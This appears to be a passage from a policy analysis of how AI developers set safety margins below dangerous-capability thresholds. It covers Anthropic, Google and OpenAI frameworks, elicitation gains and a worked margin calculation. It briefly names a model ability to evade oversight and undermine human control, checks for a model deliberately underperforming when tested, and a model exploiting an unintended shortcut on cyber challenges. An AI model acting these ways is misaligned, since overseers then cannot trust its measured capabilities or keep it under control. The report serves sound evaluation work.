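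The missing post-training gains are large. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying factors of 4.2 for more computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. On a logarithmic scale, post-training accounts for about 31% of that growth. This share depends on the informal threefold figure, and the period ended before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. A developer can try to convert post-training improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, but the result depends on the task.

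Stating the margin in months avoids the conversion but assumes a steady pace of progress. If post-training gains sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, six months of gains would amount to a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.7, but a rule written in months would stay the same.

Outsiders are also unlikely to work out a model's effective compute from its speed or price. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus while running faster and costing less.

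Compute and months are more useful for deciding when to test than for stating how far below the threshold a model must be. Points on a named test, with the tools and budget specified, are a better unit for that distance because a regulator can rerun the test. The regulator would still need evidence of how the points relate to danger, and a replacement test once models approach the top score.

### Task length, judgement and version 3.4

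A developer that measures capability by task length can extend the scale as models improve by adding longer tasks. In 2024 Anthropic used a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint below its threshold for automating AI research. It treated a model that couldn't do them as below that threshold.

Suppose the red line is at 32-hour tasks and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months. A line at 8 hours would give eight months' warning. But if one expert needs two hours for a task and another needs eight, their times differ by a factor of four, which is as large as the whole margin.

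A checkpoint also stops being informative once models pass it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, observes that models scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic had also surveyed employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do a staff member's job. The reviewers noted that one respondent had never directly given the answer attributed to them, and assumed that Anthropic would correct its report. Outsiders can catch such errors only if they can see the underlying answers. Anthropic itself wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

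Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, 2026, contains no numerical margin. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, a phrase the policy does not quantify. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

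The remaining figures help define the red line. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of an 81-fold effective scale-up in a year, compared with a baseline of ninefold.

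Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information. By then it is too late to check a margin below the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review earlier.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Readers can tell that the company was less sure than before, but not whether three more months of post-training would change its judgment.

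## Operating an alert threshold

Google sets alert thresholds so that it has time to act before a model reaches a capability threshold, which Google calls a critical level. When it announced the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to be warned before they reached a critical level. Gemini models have since crossed alert thresholds for two kinds of risk, and Google's reports describe how it responded.

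### From setting the line to acting on it

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on April 17, 2026, places each alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level. The threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also use expert assessments and other information. If the critical level is a score of 60, scores rise by 2 points a month, and full assessments take place every six months, the alert threshold should be no higher than 48, because scores would rise 12 points between assessments. That figure does not allow for capability that the tests missed.

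Google runs its early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers. After further training, it checks whether the new version needs another full assessment by comparing it with the last version it fully assessed. This keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed, as they might when a European developer declares one model "similarly safe" to another. Even a clear gain doesn't require a new assessment unless Google believes the gain could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

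After a model crosses an alert threshold, Google consults experts as needed. Most of its response plans rely mainly on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting its weights from theft. Google then decides whether the model has reached the critical level itself. If the model hasn't reached that or any other level that carries duties, the framework treats the risk as acceptable.

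The duties are heavier for a model that has reached a critical level for misuse. Google must write a safety case to show that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal governance body must accept the assessment before external release. The framework also recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Its demands at the red line depend partly on competitors. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and may count a release as less risky if a rival's equally capable model is already public with poorer safeguards.

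For a model still far from the critical level, Google's other option is to move the alert threshold. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else the developer changes, such as how often it tests. In the example, suppose a model scores 50 and the developer wants to raise the threshold from 48 to 54. If the developer also starts testing every three months, a model just under 54 could gain only 6 points before the next test and would stay below 60. If the developer keeps testing every six months, the same model could reach almost 66.

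The framework also allows Google to adjust alert thresholds or test more often when progress is too fast for the existing buffer, so thresholds can be lowered as well as raised. It does not require Google to announce a change or get outside approval for one. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes no such commitment for an alert.

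### Tracked levels

Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both lie below a critical level. A model reaches an alert threshold when it may soon become capable of contributing to severe harm, and a tracked level when it could already contribute to significant, but not severe, harm. Frontier Risk's commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the change means that some risks are tracked earlier.

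Google has set two tracked levels. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack causing significant harm. The second covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

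At a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and bring it down to an acceptable level, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. These duties limit what a company can gain by moving an alert threshold. If Google raised the CBRN alert, a model at the tracked level would still need safeguards. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, so there is no other threshold between the cyber alert and the critical level. The framework also doesn't quantify the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, so it's hard for an outsider to tell whether Google has put a model at the right level.

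### What happened when Gemini models crossed the line

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contain most of the public record. According to Google, none of the four models in the table reached a critical level.

| Model | Cyber alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Crossed | Crossed; Google at first could not rule out the critical level |
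| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Crossed | Not crossed, under revised criteria |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Crossed | Not crossed |

Google measures cyber capability with challenges that simulate parts of an attack. Its first set, developed with another organisation, contains 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each isolates one difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model can run commands, write scripts and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, and one success counts as solving it. The number of attempts matters when a model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

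The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11. Google made the cautious choice to count both, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

Google had expected this set to become too easy for models and had commissioned a second set of 13 challenges, each requiring a complete, multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level, which a model reaches when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm.

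The second set is more relevant because the critical level concerns whole attacks, not isolated skills. But a score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show that the model is far below that level. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a model succeeds at each 10% of the time. It would complete the attack once in 10,000 tries on average, so it would almost certainly score zero in 100 attempts. If its success rate at each stage rose to 40%, it would have about a 93% chance of completing the attack at least once in 100 attempts. Tracking how many stages the model completes would give earlier warning of such a jump.

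Gemini 3.1 Pro was better still at cyber tasks, but Google again judged that it did not provide enough help to reach the critical level. Google also tested its Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on each answer. That mode did considerably worse once Google accounted for its cost, and it did not appear more capable even with a lot of computation. This is evidence against the possibility that the tests missed capability that extra computation would reveal, but other changes, such as better tools, could still reveal more.

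According to the model card, as long as a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Once a model crosses the threshold, Google can no longer assume this and has to test each new model directly against the critical level. In cyber, it has had to do this since Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could restore some warning by setting a second alert on the harder test, for example at 3 of the 13 complete attacks.

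The Gemini 3 models stayed below the alert threshold for AI research, but readers cannot tell by how much because Google reported their scores without saying what score would trigger the alert. Google tested the models on tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take human engineers several hours. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on a scale where 1 represents a human-written solution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 three months later. Google described the first result as "substantially below" the alert threshold and the second only as below it.

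An early warning is particularly important for one of Google's critical levels for AI research. A model reaches that level once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. By the time the company can confirm this, the acceleration has already begun. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) therefore looks at the company's own research as well as at tests. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, although models are automating some parts of the work.

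The same report is the first of these to assess CBRN capability separately against the critical level and the new tracked level. It also considers whether Argon might have recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

Google released both of its Gemini 4 models in stages. On September 30, Riley reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026) that defenders would get Argon first. A month later, Constantin reported the same arrangement for its successor, Carbon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026). Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) and described its cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art.

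Restricted access can be a safeguard, since version 3.1 lets Google count a small, private release as less risky than a public one. But a developer may restrict a model at any capability level, so a staged release is not evidence that Argon or Carbon reached the critical level for cyber.

### Better calibration, or a shrinking margin?

The CBRN alert is harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed it, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, and Google published version 3 of its framework on September 22. The alert therefore changed through a revision of the whole framework, not through a response plan for one model.

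Google says the new criteria are "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The old method focused mainly on what a model could do in isolation, while the new one estimates how much extra harm could result. There are good reasons for the change. A model can answer biology questions accurately without giving a novice usable laboratory instructions. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that in biology and chemistry it mostly saved time. Outside testers found that it gave people with less technical training little help and sometimes hindered them. Google DeepMind (2025) also said the revision drew on lessons from using earlier versions.

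A less favourable reading is that Google moved the line because a model had crossed it. Gemini 3 Pro appears to have known at least as much as Deep Think, so it might well have crossed the old alert. It did notably better on questions about cloning DNA, and its score on a test of virology troubleshooting was not significantly different. Google called Gemini 3 Pro's information "accurate and occasionally actionable" and Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable", but put both models below the new alert. It said that both still lacked the novelty and detail needed to significantly help less well-resourced attackers.

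The timing alone proves little, because a company can learn that an alert threshold is in the wrong place by seeing a model cross it. Google's later conclusion that Deep Think was below the critical level does not show that the alert was too low, because an alert is supposed to go off before a model reaches that level. To justify a higher alert threshold, Google would need evidence that models remained further from the critical level than they could advance before the next assessment.

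The case for better calibration is therefore stronger for the critical level than for the alert. In its main account of the results, Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN status only under the revised criteria. If it had also reported the result under the old criteria, readers could have seen whether the result reflected a change in the model or in the criteria. Google handled the cyber alert better in this respect, because it added a harder test without declaring the old alert uncrossed.

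The effect on CBRN safeguards has been small so far, since Google kept them for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the framework no longer requires a response plan for a model below the alert threshold, so keeping the safeguards is largely Google's choice.

### When a company cannot rule out danger

The alert threshold mainly covers progress between assessments. Google uses a second margin for errors in the assessment itself. If the evidence cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, Google classifies the model as having reached it and applies the corresponding safeguards. Google says this includes a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and in its account of how harm might occur.

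A cannot-rule-out classification works like a margin whose size depends on how much the testers know. Suppose they believe better elicitation could add up to 15 points to a model's score. With a red line of 60, they can rule out danger for a model that scores 44 but not for one that scores 46. The effective margin is 15 points, even if nobody has written that number down. If more thorough testing shows the possible gain is only 8 points, the cut-off rises from 45 to 52. A developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to test more thoroughly.

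The difficulty is deciding how much doubt should stop a company from clearing a model. If testers give a model a 2% chance of being over the red line, a company that tolerates a 5% chance would clear it, while one that tolerates only 1% would not. Both could say they followed the same rule. None of the companies below attached a probability to the decisions described here.

Anthropic made such a classification in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's evaluations included long virology tasks, tests of evading DNA-synthesis screening, and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The results did not allow Anthropic to rule out ASL-3 uplift. It later called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would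 help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

Anthropic still released Opus 4 with the precaution in place. The release safeguards targeted only certain tasks related to CBRN weapons, so most users would have had little reason to encounter them. If the model was below the threshold, treating it as if it were above imposed only a modest burden, though Anthropic also had to maintain stronger security.

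OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, explains that OpenAI saw a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices create dangerous biological agents. OpenAI's research suggested that an attacker would probably need to ask repeated questions over weeks or months, which would give the company a chance to detect and stop the attempt. OpenAI could therefore apply the High safeguards and still offer the product.

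In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This is the same kind of doubt, but the consequences are much greater because Critical can halt development, while High only requires safeguards before release. The same 2% chance of being over the line could mean extra monitoring for one model and a halt to work on another. A company facing a halt has a much stronger incentive to decide that its evidence rules out the capability, so the standard of proof matters most at the highest threshold.

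Companies can also reverse a precautionary classification, as Google did when further analysis convinced it that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below the CBRN critical level. They can also decide against one despite growing doubt, as Anthropic did when it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it was less sure than it had been about earlier models. To check either decision, an outsider would need to know how much capability the company thought its tests could have missed, and what evidence it had for that estimate.

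## Estimating how much capability a test has missed

The most direct way to find out how much a test missed is to repeat it on the same model with better elicitation. In the running example, better tools raised the score from 30 to 45. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2023. Some found no measurable gain, while one found that a model could complete tasks six times as long.

### Gains on one model and progress between models

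A second test measures how much capability the first one missed only if the model has not changed in between. Growth in time horizons, a common measure of AI progress, compares models with their successors, so it does not show how much any one test missed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, or rising roughly tenfold in a year. That rate helps a developer decide how much to allow for the time between tests.

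Suppose a model completes 2-hour tasks in January on a small computing budget, and its successor completes 8-hour tasks in May on a larger one. To separate progress from capability the first test missed, testers would have to retest the January model on the larger budget. If it then completes 4-hour tasks, the first test missed a factor of two, and the other factor of two is progress.

Even models with the same name can differ in capability. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anyone who attributed that result to better testing of the older version would mistake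 Anthropic's further work on the model for capability that earlier tests had missed.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad attempt to put post-training enhancements on one scale. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as follows:

1. Measure a model's performance without the enhancement, and note the computation used to train it, *C*.
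2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computation, *C′*, that a model without the enhancement would need to match that performance.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One example in the survey is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. It needed no training, but each answer took about ten times as much computation. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many above 20.

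Gains of this size can exceed the sixfold margins that Anthropic and Google adopted in 2023 and 2024. An enhancement with a gain of 20 would take a model from a factor of six below the dangerous level to a factor of about three above it. But Anthropic's separate 1% rule already counted cheap enhancements it knew about, so its sixfold margin did not have to cover all of them. Most of the gains also applied to a narrow set of tasks; a calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic without making it better at virology.

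The scale also exaggerates some gains. If ten times more training computation would raise a score by only 1 point, an enhancement that adds 3 points counts as a thousandfold gain. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers. When Minerva also chose the most common of several answers, their simplest method estimated a 1,200,000-fold gain on one mathematics test and a 12-fold gain on a broader science test. They called some of these estimates implausibly high.

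Davidson and colleagues relied on papers that introduced new techniques and ran no experiments themselves. The researchers behind those papers had reasons to pick tests on which their own techniques did well. The survey is good evidence that a cheap enhancement can improve a model as much as a great deal of extra training, but a developer should not use its multipliers to set a margin without adjusting them.

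### What METR got out of GPT-4

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, partly to inform the size of safety margins. The tasks included programming, research questions and repairing faulty servers. With a simple scaffold, the original pretrained model completed about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's improved version from June 2023 completed 30% with the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

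METR then tried to improve on the June version. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A test of the pretrained model would therefore have missed at least 25 points, while a test of the June version would have missed perhaps 8. This suggests that most of the easy gains come from basic training to follow instructions and act as an agent. Two public scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, which shows that a careless setup can lower a score.

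METR said its estimates could be too high or too low. It had favoured tasks on which it expected its agents to differ, which may have inflated the gains. But it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and someone with the weights might have achieved more. The largest gain from elicitation only matched the step from one model generation to the next. This is a more modest result than the one *Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing, that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions.

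METR (2024) published elicitation guidelines at the same time, advising testers to aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement. A developer that follows this advice needs a margin only for the capability that its tests still miss after a serious effort to elicit it. The 8-point gain is closer to that remainder than the 25-point gain is, but it comes from one team testing one model with 2023 techniques.

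### Larger token budgets

Since then, most new evidence has come from letting models work for longer. Testers usually cap how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a model may use on each attempt. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was close to finishing.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular set much higher token caps. Models released in or after November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher cap, the average attempt cost around $10 and none cost more than $60, so any determined attacker could afford it.

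AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, an attacker who spent 200 million tokens would succeed about 41% of the time. These figures are illustrative and the pattern must stop somewhere, but a developer that tested only at 2 million tokens could not tell where.

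The effect on time horizons is larger still. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon for cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. These are 80% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the most capable models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold difference is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

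AISI has kept the lower cap for tracking trends because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is below a red line because it holds scores down.

Token caps also hide ability on long tasks, which may be the ones a developer most needs to measure. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise nearly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks. One of its simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer worried about complete attacks on company networks could therefore see a low score that mostly reflected its own token limit.

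AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on The Last Ones and a shorter attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement required no particular skill from the operator. Citing the same research, Bowley reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, ran for around ten hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps.

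Results outside cyber are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger budgets than usual on five public tests:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average score rose by 11.7 percentage points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, it rose by 11.9 points between about 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
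- On two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by 1.3 and 0.3 points.
- On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, it rose by 0.3 points.

On software tasks, the study measured only the last part of the gain from extra tokens, because testers already use up to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. In its summary of this work, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. A developer that tests at 1 million tokens has therefore missed far more capability than one that tests at 7 million, even with the same model and tasks.

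The gain also depends on whether the model can check its work. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 points without it. Someone attacking a computer system gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to learn of a mistake. The higher figure is therefore a better guide for cyber, and the lower one for biology.

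Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, and a user without feedback would not know which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR (2026) checked whether its own scaffolds were limiting models' performance. ReAct, the simplest, has the model act, look at the result and act again. Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate each action. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models.

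METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. This supports the view that extra tokens help less with some software tasks than with cyberattacks, at least once the budget is in the millions.

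*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences on a test of general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds with a separate planning stage. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 percentage points higher with a planning scaffold than with ReAct. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only about 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

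The 28-point gap may overstate the scaffold's effect. A software fault interrupted many of the Opus runs, and if those runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning. A scaffold that makes a model plan may substitute for that reasoning, in which case the gain would be smaller in a normal test.

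The two studies are consistent if the gain from further elicitation depends mostly on the quality of the starting point. METR had spent years developing its scaffolds, and replacing them with other good ones made little difference. Starace started from a standard baseline that nobody had adapted to the models. An earlier experiment by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, is also consistent with this explanation. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

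### Further training and outside testers

Public evidence is thinnest for further reinforcement learning, which may produce some of the largest gains. Measuring those gains requires a model's weights and scores from before and after the training, and developers usually release only the finished product. The best-documented case in Davidson and colleagues' survey is InstructGPT, from 2022. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning that took about 0.2% as much computation as pretraining. This increased people's preference for the model's answers by more than making the model 130 times larger would have. But the training had optimised for exactly those preferences, and the model improved little or not at all on many other language tests.

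That is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would improve a model in 2026. METR's 25-point gain for GPT-4 is no better, because it combines the effects of all of OpenAI's post-training. Developers have run more relevant experiments by fine-tuning their own models to be as dangerous as possible.

Outside testers could also check how much capability a developer's test missed. If a developer reported a score of 30 and an independent team later got 42 from the same model on the same test, the developer would have missed at least 12 points. After ten such comparisons, the developer would have a record of its errors, the kind of evidence the European code asks developers to consider.

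Outside evaluations rarely produce such pairs of scores. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR used its own tasks, so this result can't be directly compared with a score on one of OpenAI's tests. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. For a valid comparison, a developer would have to share a test, the settings it used and the score it got, and let outsiders repeat the test after release.

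Sampling error makes small gains hard to see. METR put the plausible range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The new set includes 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, though METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. With errors this large, a better scaffold could increase a model's horizon by half without the gain being noticeable, although running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of the noise.

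### How far the figures can be trusted

| Study | Model and starting point | Enhancement | Extra cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Various models up to 2023 | One technique at a time | Usually under 1% of training computation; sometimes far more per answer | Mostly above 5 times the training computation |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 before post-training | OpenAI's post-training | Not published | 5% to 30% |
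| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | Better tools and a choice of eight actions | Several times the tokens | 30% to 38%, not significant |
| AISI, cyber tasks | A recent model with 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | About $10 per attempt | 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| AISI, simulated attacks | Seven models with 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | About $80 for the best Opus 4.6 attempt | Up to 59% |
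| McFadyen and colleagues, mathematics | Six models with 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | Ten times the tokens | 11.7 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Six models with 16 million tokens | 30 million tokens | Nearly twice the tokens | 0.3 points |
| Starace | Opus 4.7 in ReAct | Scaffold with a planning stage | Extra planning steps | Up to 28 points |
| METR, 2026 | Opus 4.5 in ReAct | Claude Code | Same token budget | None measurable |

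None of these studies tested help with biological or chemical weapons. HealthBench is the closest in subject, but it tests medical advice, and its tiny gain may partly reflect how the researchers graded the answers. A developer that applied either the large gains from cyber or the small gain from medicine to biology would be guessing, so it needs comparisons on its own biology tests.

The data are also a poor guide to the worst cases, which a margin has to cover. McFadyen and colleagues averaged the mathematics gains over six models, and the spread was almost as large as the average. Suppose a developer wants to know the gain that only one model in twenty would exceed. With six independent measurements, there is only about a 26% chance that even the largest reaches that level. The developer would need 59 measurements for a 95% chance. Models from the same company resemble each other, so they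 do not count as independent, and the real shortage is worse. Very large gains do happen, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump at exploiting software flaws showed.

A developer also cannot simply add together the gains from different techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques aimed at the same task give diminishing returns, but found few studies that measured them both separately and together. One exception was AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, whose developers added six techniques one after another. Its success rate started at 6.7% and then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions slightly lowered the score, and two others produced most of the improvement. Techniques can also reinforce each other. A large token budget helps much less if the scaffold cannot keep track of a long task, so AISI had its models summarise their earlier work as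 they went.

Published gains probably overstate what a typical technique adds, because researchers have little reason to write about prompts and tools that did nothing. The 2026 studies are less affected, because Starace registered his predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, and METR published a finding of no difference. Even so, the measured gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds will usually be somewhat too large, because chance partly determines which scaffolds rank first and last.

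As developers get better at testing, they seem to miss less capability because of poor scaffolds. METR's later efforts added little to setups that were already good. But limited token budgets miss more capability in newer models, because those models make better use of large budgets. A budget that captured nearly everything an older model could do may miss a large part of what its successor can do. Newer models gain less from other techniques, such as splitting the budget between several separate attempts. On the mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse when the researchers split the tokens among ten attempts than when they spent them all on one.

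An old estimate of missed capability may therefore be wrong for a new model, so a developer should measure it again each time. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether scores were still rising by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it. If a model scores 30 with 25 million tokens and 34 with 50 million, its score is rising by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in budget. They treated a curve as nearly flat when this rate was below 1 point. On AISI's main set of cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

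## Calculating the size of the margin

A developer that has estimated how much its tests miss can turn that estimate into a margin in five steps:

1. Convert the unelicited gains into points on the test.
2. Describe them as a distribution, since nobody knows the exact gain for the next model.
3. Add the sampling error of the score.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of a miss, meaning the chance that a model that only just passes is really over the red line.
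5. Find the margin that leaves exactly that chance, and subtract it from the red line.

The method comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM (2012), an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a limit, calls the gap between the limit and the highest acceptable reading a guard band. It assumes that the tester has already corrected for any known bias. Capability tests tend to underestimate capability, so a margin for AI has to include both a correction for that bias and the guard band.

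### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The red line is 60 points, and each doubling of effective compute adds 6 points to a model's score. The developer expresses unelicited gains as compute-equivalent gains, and thinks that half of them are below 5 times and 90% are below 20 times. The score's standard error from sampling is 3 points.

A fivefold gain equals 2.32 doublings, or 13.9 points. A twentyfold gain equals 4.32 doublings, or 25.9 points.

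The developer assumes that the gains follow a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that multiply. The gains in points then form a bell curve centred on 13.9. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. Here that distance is 12 points, so the standard deviation is 12 / 1.28, or about 9.36.

If the sampling error is independent of the gain, the developer can combine the two by adding their squares and taking the square root:

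√(9.36² + 3²) ≈ 9.83

For a 10% chance of a miss, the margin is

13.9 + 1.28 × 9.83 ≈ 26.5 points.

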